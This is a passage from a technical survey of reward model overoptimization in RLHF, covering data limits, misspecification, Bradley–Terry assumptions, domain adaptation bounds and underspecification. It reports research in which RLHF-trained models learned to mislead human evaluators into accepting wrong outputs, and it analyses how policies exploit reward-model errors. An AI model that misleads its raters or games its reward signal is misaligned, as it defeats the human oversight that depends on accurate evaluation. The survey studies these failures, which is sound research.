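Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. The penalty is a crude form of pessimism, though, because it penalizes any response that the starting policy rarely produces, even one like $a_4$ whose reward the comparisons determine well. Their exact method needs a confidence region, which is hard to compute for a neural network, so a common substitute is to train several models and use the lowest score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization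 in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for DPO, optimizing the minimum reward over an ensemble.

### How much reward a given number of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, but found no clean law for how it depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one, in which the attainable gain with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ scales as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

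In their model there is a large pool of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The starting policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward, and nobody knows the rewards when choosing which pairs to compare. A policy may then use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$. Its expected gain $G$ in true reward satisfies

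$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality on how far a change of distribution can raise an average. For any function $f$, the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Taking $f$ to be $t$ times the reward's distance above its mean, for a positive number $t$, gives

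$$tG \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing in the data distinguishes any other response from the average. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even if their exact rewards were known, a policy could do no better than output the best of them, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Because the number of relevant responses is random, the bound has $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $\log m$.

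Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They use the whole budget to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them completely. The policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant responses at random and returns the highest-ranked. This keeps the KL divergence within $K$. When both $K$ and the data are large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well, and the loss from the noise vanishes as $M$ grows.

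The law implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. With $p = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ceiling set by the data is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Raising it another 10% would take about 16 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward best-of-N reached at any $N$. They fitted straight lines to ten such peaks, each line using a different function of $M$. The table shows the share of variance each fit explained.

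| Function of $M$ | 0.6B proxy, exact labels | 0.6B proxy, noisy labels | 1.7B proxy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

The fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over anything faster. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since $\log M$ fits almost as well, and slightly better in the noisy 0.6B runs. With exact labels, the difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies.

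This is evidence that too little data is the cause. The smallest proxy has less than 1% of the gold model's parameters. If its limited model class were the bottleneck, its peak reward should stop rising once it had enough data, but it kept following the curve up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the curve is nearly flat by then, so a ceiling slightly beyond that point would not be visible.

The theory also leaves out generalization. It treats rewards as independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, but the proxies were scoring new responses to new prompts. The fraction $p$ stands in for whatever information carries over from the comparisons to those new responses. The good fit therefore supports the form of the law more than the mechanism the theory proposes for it.

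### A plateau or a decline

In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its posterior mean, the expected true reward given all the comparisons. A policy that relies only on these scores and the prompt earns, on average, exactly the reward the proxy predicts. Choosing high-scoring responses doesn't bias the prediction, because a posterior mean already discounts high scores that rest on little evidence. Once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, the true reward levels off, and further optimization against this proxy neither raises nor lowers it.

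Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which too little data cannot fully explain if the reward model is ideal, meaning that it gives the posterior mean. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peaks of their curves, so they did not test the decline. But ordinary reward models are fitted by maximum likelihood and do not give posterior means. Maximum likelihood does not discount sparse evidence, which is why it put length 2 ahead after six wins in ten.

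A small calculation shows that this can be enough. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 99% of responses exactly right. The other 1% are a rare kind with few comparisons, and their scores contain a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If the rewards and errors are normally distributed, the posterior mean for the rare kind is the score divided by 26. Best-of-N then returns responses with the following average true reward.

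| $N$ | Plain scores | Posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

With plain scores, the true reward rises and then collapses, as in overoptimization, although more comparisons of the rare kind would remove the error. The true reward falls because some scores have larger errors than others. If every score had an error with a standard deviation of 1, the selected response's true reward would average half its score and keep rising with $N$.

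Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of large reward errors in the limit of strong optimization depends on the errors' tails. They use "misspecification" for any error in the reward, including error from insufficient data. Weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the true reward without bound if the error and the true reward are independent, both are light-tailed (extreme values become exponentially rare), and the true reward has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy by occasionally producing a response with an enormous error. Its true reward can then remain no higher than the initial policy's.

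The errors in the table above are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, so the favourable result applies. The true reward recovers, but only to about 0.6 at $N = 100{,}000$. It can therefore go through a long decline before it approaches the guaranteed limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. That makes the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for this model, although they caution that real errors are probably not independent of true reward. A misspecified class can also produce errors that are large on rare responses and small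 elsewhere, so a decline alone does not show whether misspecification or too little data caused it.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the optimized policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The two accounts differ on what to do with the old comparisons. If the source and the target each supply 1,000 comparisons in the three-length example, the expected avoidable loss on the target is as follows:

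| Training data | Parabola (well-specified) | Straight line (misspecified) |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons only | 0.0046 | 0.33 |
| New comparisons only | 0.0010 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 0.11 |

Compared with using the new data alone, pooling halves the parabola's error but makes the straight line worse.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a version of this comparison. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policy had 410 million. The researchers restarted the policy from the same checkpoint in every round. They trained each round's reward model on the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data.

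After a single round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive with all three datasets. Pooling all the data gave the highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and this advantage was already visible in the second round. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest data alone.

Both comparisons favour too little data as the cause. If the model class were too small to fit all rounds at once, it should have done worse on the mixed sample than on the newest data, which was the same size, but it didn't. The full pool and the mixed sample draw on the same rounds and differ mainly in size, so the gain from pooling comes from having more data. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed as more rounds were pooled, while the network stayed the same size. Wolf and colleagues add that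 Bai and colleagues, who first used iterated RLHF, had also blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data.

This test distinguishes the two accounts less clearly than the three-length version does. Each policy restarted from the original checkpoint, so the reward model had to be accurate along the whole path from ordinary responses to optimized ones, and old comparisons help with the early part of that path under either account. The researchers also measured the policy's gold reward, not the reward model's accuracy on the optimized responses. With only a thousand instructions per round, estimation error was bound to matter. A limit set by the model class could be more visible with the 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues used for summarization.

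Wolf and colleagues also found that fresh labels have limits. Improvements mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. Policies that started from the previous round's policy often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, and in one such variant the average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged optimization had reduced the variety of these policies' responses. A reward model can be accurate on the current policy's responses and still be of little use if the policy no longer produces better responses for it to reward.

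## The case that the preference model is wrong

Both the misspecified-network account and the too-little-data account assume that annotators' choices follow one true reward function through the Bradley–Terry formula. If the choices don't, even a network that can assign any score to each response is misspecified, and a larger network would not help.

### What a single score can represent

If the preference model gives each response a single score, two of the win rates among three responses determine the third. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a lead of one point, so A must lead C by two points and win 88% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 73% of the time, no scores reproduce all three rates, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle.

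*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a way to collect data that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. The winning and losing responses are drawn independently from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, which gives each response $y$ the score $\log(p_+(y)/p_-(y))$. Developers can do this by pairing a strong model's outputs with a weak model's and always marking the strong model's output as the winner. A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one then scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. But the score measures how the two models differ, which may not match what people want.

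For other data, Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, as with any misspecified class.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A single score often cannot fit the win rates because annotators disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. Their example is a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of users, lowering their utility by one point, and helps the other 20%, raising theirs by ten. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but the response that includes it loses 80% of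 its comparisons.

They prove that a reward model with a free score for every response ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Their theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common. The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a version for any distribution $D$ from which the two responses are drawn independently:

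$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. This holds even if the true choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

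Because $D$ is part of the definition, changing which responses the annotators compare can change the ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO orders responses in the same way, so it has the same problem. Using AI labels does not by itself avoid the problem either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that language models often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that a mixture of several consistent orderings predicts their choices better than one ordering with noise.

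### A reversal with an unrestricted network

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Everyone then prefers B to C, and 55% prefer A to both B and C. The reward model can give each response any score and has unlimited training data. The table shows the fit for two mixes of comparison pairs.

| | Annotators | All pairs equally common | 90% A–B pairs, 5% each of the others |
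|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% | 54% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% | 79% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% | 76% |
| Score of B minus score of A | – | +0.53 | −0.15 |

When all pairs are equally common, B scores higher than A because everyone prefers B to C. When most comparisons are between A and B, the model has to fit that pair closely, so A scores higher. The two scores are equal when A–B pairs make up 69% of the comparisons. If the responses are drawn independently, B ranks first when C makes up more than 10% of them, and A does when C makes up less.

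Optimizing the policy can cause this reversal. Suppose the starting policy writes A, B and C equally often, and developers optimize it against the first fitted reward model with $\beta = 0.5$. The new policy writes B 72% of the time, A 25% and C 3%. If the same annotators compare the new policy's responses, the refitted reward model ranks A above B. The labelling rule has not changed, and neither estimation error nor the network's size causes the reversal.

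Importance weighting would recover the second fit from the old comparisons, but the second fit isn't clearly better. A majority prefers A to either rival, while nobody ranks B last. Choosing between A and B means deciding how much the preferences of the 45% who rank A last should count.

Paraphrases can have the same effect as a change of policy. If the dataset contains ten versions of A, ten of B and one of C, the fit ranks A first. Adding four more paraphrases of C puts B first, although this adds no information about A or B. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that ordinary reward model training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. In a test on one prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the weighted fit much less than the ordinary fit.

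Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards dishonest labelling. If all pairs are equally common, the annotators who favour A can make it rank first by pretending to prefer C to B. This works if slightly more than 35% of all annotators do it.

### Winner-takes-all labels

Experiments with gold reward models can break the Bradley–Terry assumption even without disagreement between annotators. Gao and colleagues used winner-takes-all labels, in which the response with the higher gold score always wins, because randomly sampled labels gave noisier results. The loss then has no minimum, because once the scores rank every pair correctly, doubling them lowers it further. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the winner leads by one point, 0.13 when it leads by two and 0.02 when it leads by four. In practice, early stopping or a penalty on large scores has to set the scale.

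These labels record only the order of the responses. Suppose nine responses have gold rewards of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.8, and a tenth has a reward of 5. If all pairs are equally common and developers penalize large scores, the proxy's scores for the best and second-best responses differ by as much as its scores for the second-worst and worst, although the true gaps are 4.2 and 0.1. Rescaling the proxy's scores afterwards, as Gao and colleagues did, corrects its overall confidence but cannot recover the relative sizes of the gaps.

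An unrestricted network would still get the order of responses right under any mix of pairs, because ranking every pair the way the gold model does lets it drive the loss towards zero. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order, so losing the gaps between scores would not affect it. But under a KL penalty, those gaps determine how much more likely each response becomes.

Developers produce similar labels from human judgements when they keep only the majority verdict on each pair. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems do this, and that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A comes first under either mix of pairs, but the labels no longer reflect the 45% who rank it last. If the majorities form a cycle, the ranking again depends on the mix. When one of three responses in a cycle makes up 80% of the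 data, the response that beats it ranks first.

### Raters who misjudge the new responses

The covariate shift assumption that the labeling rule stays fixed fails if new annotators use a different rule. Even if raters keep the same rule, they may apply it to responses on which it works badly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often human evaluators misjudged whether a model's output was correct.

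| Task and reward model | Error before RLHF | Error after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. After RLHF, evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs as correct, and on question answering they more often did so with complete confidence. RLHF had raised human approval without necessarily making the outputs more correct.

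This could happen without violating the covariate shift assumption. Persuasive wrong answers might have fooled the same evaluators before training, when the policy seldom wrote them. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of persuasive wrong answers. A reward model that learns these rates perfectly has no avoidable loss on any distribution, yet it ranks persuasive wrong answers first. A larger network would only reproduce the raters' mistakes more accurately. Fresh comparisons help when there is too little data, but here they would come from the same raters and contain the same mistakes.

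Models of rater quality cover only part of this problem. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) assumes that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random. This gives careless raters less weight, but because a rater's probability is the same for all responses, the model cannot describe a careful rater who is fooled only by certain responses. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by a trust weight for each expert, which is negative for an expert who systematically prefers the worse option. Reversing the signs of the reward and every trust weight leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons alone do not determine which experts to trust.

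### What richer preference models fix

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by using a single score when users disagree. In their model, each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with personal utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. If a user picks a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6. At that value, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3. For RLHF without a KL limit, the upper bound is the square of this, about 5.5, provided the two responses in each pair are drawn independently.

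With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which nearly all the data compare $a$ or $b$ with a popular response $c$. Most users value $c$ highly and $a$ slightly, while a tiny minority values only $b$. The minority is just large enough that $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so $b$ gets a higher score than $a$. The starting policy hardly ever produces $c$, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. This leaves $a$ and $b$, which the data rarely compare directly. The trained policy produces $b$, although $a$ has a far higher average utility. The construction depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the starting policy, and the researchers leave open how RLHF performs when the two match.

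Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with an estimated win rate for every pair, and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. In the example with 55% and 45%, it chooses A however often each pair appears in the data, because it depends only on the win rates. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable 2.3 in the case above, with or without a KL limit. The method still needs enough comparisons to estimate each pair's win rate, so estimation error remains.

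A pairwise model must also generalize to new responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the general preference model, which scores a pair of responses jointly, with the score changing sign when the two are swapped. Such a score can represent cycles. For example, if three responses sit a third of a turn apart on a circle and the score is 0.47 times the sine of the angle from one to the other, the model reproduces the cycle of 60% majorities described earlier. If the larger class contains the true win rates, the classical result applies and the shift bias disappears.

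Another approach makes the reward of each response a random quantity. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two rewards always follows a logistic distribution of the same width. Siththaranjan and colleagues let the width vary in their distributional method. One version gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and models the choice as

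$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This nearly solves the three-response example. With a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 100 for A, means of 0 and −1 for B and C, and standard deviations of 0.1 for both, the model matches all three win rates to within half a percentage point. Changing the mix of pairs then hardly matters. The wide distribution for A also reveals that annotators disagree about it, so developers can choose between A, with the higher mean, and B, with the better worst case. This version cannot represent a cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins a majority.

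The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Because the objective could be inferred from the prompt, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data for the opposite objective. They then compared models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. A second version of the method, which spreads each response's reward over ten possible values, did so in 32.1% of pairs when ranking by the mean, but in only 13.4% when ranking by the first percentile. Ranking by the first percentile gave 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks therefore came from ranking by the low end of the distribution, since ranking by the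 mean did worse than the ordinary model.

Per-user models are meant to recover the hidden context. Some of the methods reviewed by Gölz and colleagues sort users into clusters, fit a reward model to each, and optimize for the worst-off cluster. Others infer a set of hidden traits for each user, which lets the policy adapt to that person. These methods need richer data than a pool of anonymous pairwise comparisons. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

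Even a perfect model of the win rates may not reveal the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their win rates are the same.

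### How good an approximation a single score is

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model can reply that developers mainly need it to rank responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and that the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the model's formula for preference probabilities is wrong, but annotators still prefer the response with the higher utility more often.

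Suppose the true win rate is an increasing function $F$ of the difference in utility, so that $\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z[F(u(y)-u(z))]$. The Borda count then rises with $u(y)$ whatever the distribution of $z$. So if each response has a free score, the wrong noise formula never reverses the order, however the responses shift. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if disagreement has the same distribution for every response. The order can be wrong when some responses are more divisive than others, as A is in the example.

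Whether a shift reverses the order also depends on how evenly annotators are split. If a share $m$ of annotators ranks the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then B comes first only when C makes up more than $2m-1$ of the responses. This threshold is 10% for $m = 0.55$, 50% for $m = 0.75$ and 80% for $m = 0.9$. If every pair were equally contested, the agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues cite would correspond to splits of about 75 to 25 and 87 to 13, and only a large shift would reverse the order. But annotators could still split almost evenly on a few pairs, and scaling studies find little benefit from larger reward models on subjective preferences.

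Comparisons by AI judges offer some support for the single score. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry scores to such comparisons after discarding part of the data, and the scores predicted held-out comparisons no worse than each pair's observed win rate did. The paper warns that a judge with a stable bias towards long answers may produce consistent comparisons too, so a good fit does not show that the scores measure quality.

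The gold-model experiments give the strongest reason to doubt that the preference model is the main cause of overoptimization. The gold model gives each response a single score, so its preferences contain no cycles or disagreement between annotators, and those scores can't be wrong because they define the true reward. Gao and colleagues still saw the gold reward rise and then fall. Their winner-takes-all labels distort the spacing of the learned reward model's scores, but a distortion that preserves the order cannot make best-of-N choose worse responses as $N$ grows. The decline under best-of-N therefore requires errors in the order itself, which could come from limited data or a limited network.

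## Whether a larger model class helps, according to theory

If the errors that optimization exploits arise because the network is too small, a larger network should make fewer of them. A larger class that keeps every function of the smaller one has a best function at least as close to the truth. But it also contains more functions that fit the source comparisons equally well and score the policy's new responses differently.

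### A bound with two opposing terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error of a classifier trained on the source. For a reward model, the classifier picks the winner of each pair, and its error is the share of pairs it gets wrong. Every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda .$$

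Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the errors on the source and the target. The middle term measures the shift by its effect on how often classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between their rates of disagreement on the source and on the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

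The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

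Enlarging the model class cannot raise $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ is a minimum over the classifiers in the class, and it cannot lower the divergence, because the divergence is a maximum over them. The three-length example shows both effects when 90% of source pairs are (0, 1) and 90% of target pairs are (1, 2). A pair counts as an error if the model's ranking disagrees with that of the majority of annotators.

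| Class | Source error of the fit | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Parabolas | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

A straight line ranks the longer response first in every pair or in none. Any two lines disagree on every pair or on no pairs, so shifting the mix of pairs doesn't change how often they disagree. Parabolas can rank each kind of pair either way, so two of them can disagree only on the (1, 2) pairs, which make up a tenth of the source and nine tenths of the target.

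Any parabola that ranks every source pair correctly must also rank the (1, 2) pairs correctly. The bound doesn't use this fact, so it is far too loose for the parabola.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergences without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A large network could probably tell an optimized policy's responses from the starting policy's almost every time. Half the divergence would then be near 1, making the bound useless. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound, which grows with the size of the model class. For a reward that is linear in 4,096 features, with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, this term alone is about 4, although no error rate can exceed 1. For reward models, the bound is more useful for identifying what affects error than for calculating it.

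### Why neither term is enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method using labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however clever, can guarantee low target error when only one of the two terms is small. This holds even under covariate shift.

Their example of a small divergence can be restated in word counts. The training responses have odd lengths from 1 to 999 words, and annotators reject them all. The policy's responses have even lengths from 2 to 1,000 words, and annotators would approve them all. The class contains the rules that approve every response below some length. The two sets of lengths alternate so finely that half the divergence is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no length occurs in both sets. A rule that rejects everything is perfect on the source and wrong on the entire target,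 and only the value of $\lambda$, which is 1, indicates that this could happen.

Annotators who would also reject the even lengths would have produced the same data. The target errors of any rule a method returns add up to 1 across the two cases, so in one of them the rule is wrong at least half the time. The second theorem uses the same argument with a small $\lambda$, placing the target in a narrow range of inputs and leaving the labels there open. In each case one rule does well on both distributions, but no method can tell from the data which case holds.

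These theorems do not contradict the classical result, because that result fixes the source distribution and lets the data grow, while the theorems require one sample size to work for every problem that meets the assumptions. The source and target distributions in the examples also have no overlap, though Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the inputs missing from the source a tiny probability would not change the phenomena.

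They also give two problems, one in which importance weighting succeeds and one in which it fails. In the first, the source distribution covers all response lengths evenly, and the target distribution contains only the longest 5%. Annotators approve everything except responses between the 85th and 95th percentiles of length. The best rule with a single cutoff approves everything below the 85th percentile, which gives a source error of 5% and a target error of 100%. Importance weighting reduces the target error to zero. A class of rules with two cutoffs would do the same without weights, because it contains the true rule and the source includes the longest responses.

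In the second problem, the target annotators reject the longest responses, while the source annotators approve them. This breaks the covariate shift assumption. On the target, the unweighted rule is always right and the weighted rule is always wrong. The rule fitted from the two-cutoff class is also always wrong, because it has learned the source's labels.

### The three-length example without overlap

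If the (1, 2) pairs are removed from the source and the target stays at 10% to 90%, the comparison between the line and the parabola changes. The straight line's unique best fit is $\theta = 1$, which ranks length 2 above length 1 and is therefore wrong on 90% of the target. For parabolas with reward $\theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$, the source data determine only that $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. The reward for length 2 minus the reward for length 1 is then $1 + 2\theta_2$, which can be any number, while the true difference is $-1$.

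The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.9 for both classes, but it comes entirely from $\lambda$ for lines and entirely from the divergence for parabolas. Enlarging the class replaces a certain error with one that depends on which parabola training produces.

Gradient descent from zero changes both parameters equally and ends at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = \tfrac12$. This parabola scores length 2 two points above length 1 and so predicts that length 2 wins 88% of the time. The line predicts 73%, and the true rate is 27%. The larger class does worse even though it contains the truth, with an avoidable target loss of 0.91 compared with 0.42 for the line.

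The outcome also depends on how developers parameterize the class. If they describe the same parabolas with the features $x-1$ and $(x-1)^2$, gradient descent ends in a tie between lengths 1 and 2. If they also multiply the squared feature by three, the lead is $-0.8$, close to the true value.

More (0, 1) comparisons would not help, and there are no (1, 2) comparisons to weight. But a small share of (1, 2) comparisons would be enough for the parabola. If they made up 1% of 100,000 source comparisons, the parabola's expected avoidable loss on the target would be about 0.0005. The line would still have $\theta \approx 0.98$ and rank the same pairs wrongly.

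### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in systems that people use. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same error on held-out source data. They contrast underspecification with structural failures, where the source data favour a misleading feature and every retrained model has the same defect.

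The simplest case is an epidemic simulated from the same equations that were then fitted to it, so the model was exactly right. Early on, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both for an illness with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 1.1$ and for one with $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.15$, but the first peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once and the second with about 30%. The fitted model's forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the optimizer started.

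Underspecification also occurs in linear models. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, varying which variant represented each cluster of highly correlated ones. All the models did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking on those patients was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their ranking on other patients.

The result closest to reward model optimization concerns random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and a trained output layer. Two such networks with different random weights had the same error on the source distribution. But a small shift of the inputs, chosen using one network's weights, tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's. Optimizing a policy against a reward model produces a similar shift, because training moves the policy toward outputs that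 this particular model overrates.

This suggests a partial test for reward models. Developers could train several with different random seeds and compare their scores on an optimized policy's responses. If the scores diverge, that suggests underspecification. If the models all make the same errors, the class may be misspecified, or the models may share a training bias like the one that led gradient descent to the same wrong parabola every time.

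### Flexible classes with good coverage

Results on flexible classes are more encouraging when the source covers the target. Several concern kernel ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the function's norm, a measure of its roughness. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that, if the density ratio's tail is not too heavy, the unweighted fit has no lasting bias when the class contains the true function or can approximate every function arbitrarily well.

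Classes based on the Gaussian kernel meet the second condition. The condition fails for polynomials of fixed degree, models with a fixed number of random features, and the kernel approximations of finite-width neural networks. These classes can still need weights even when they are very large.

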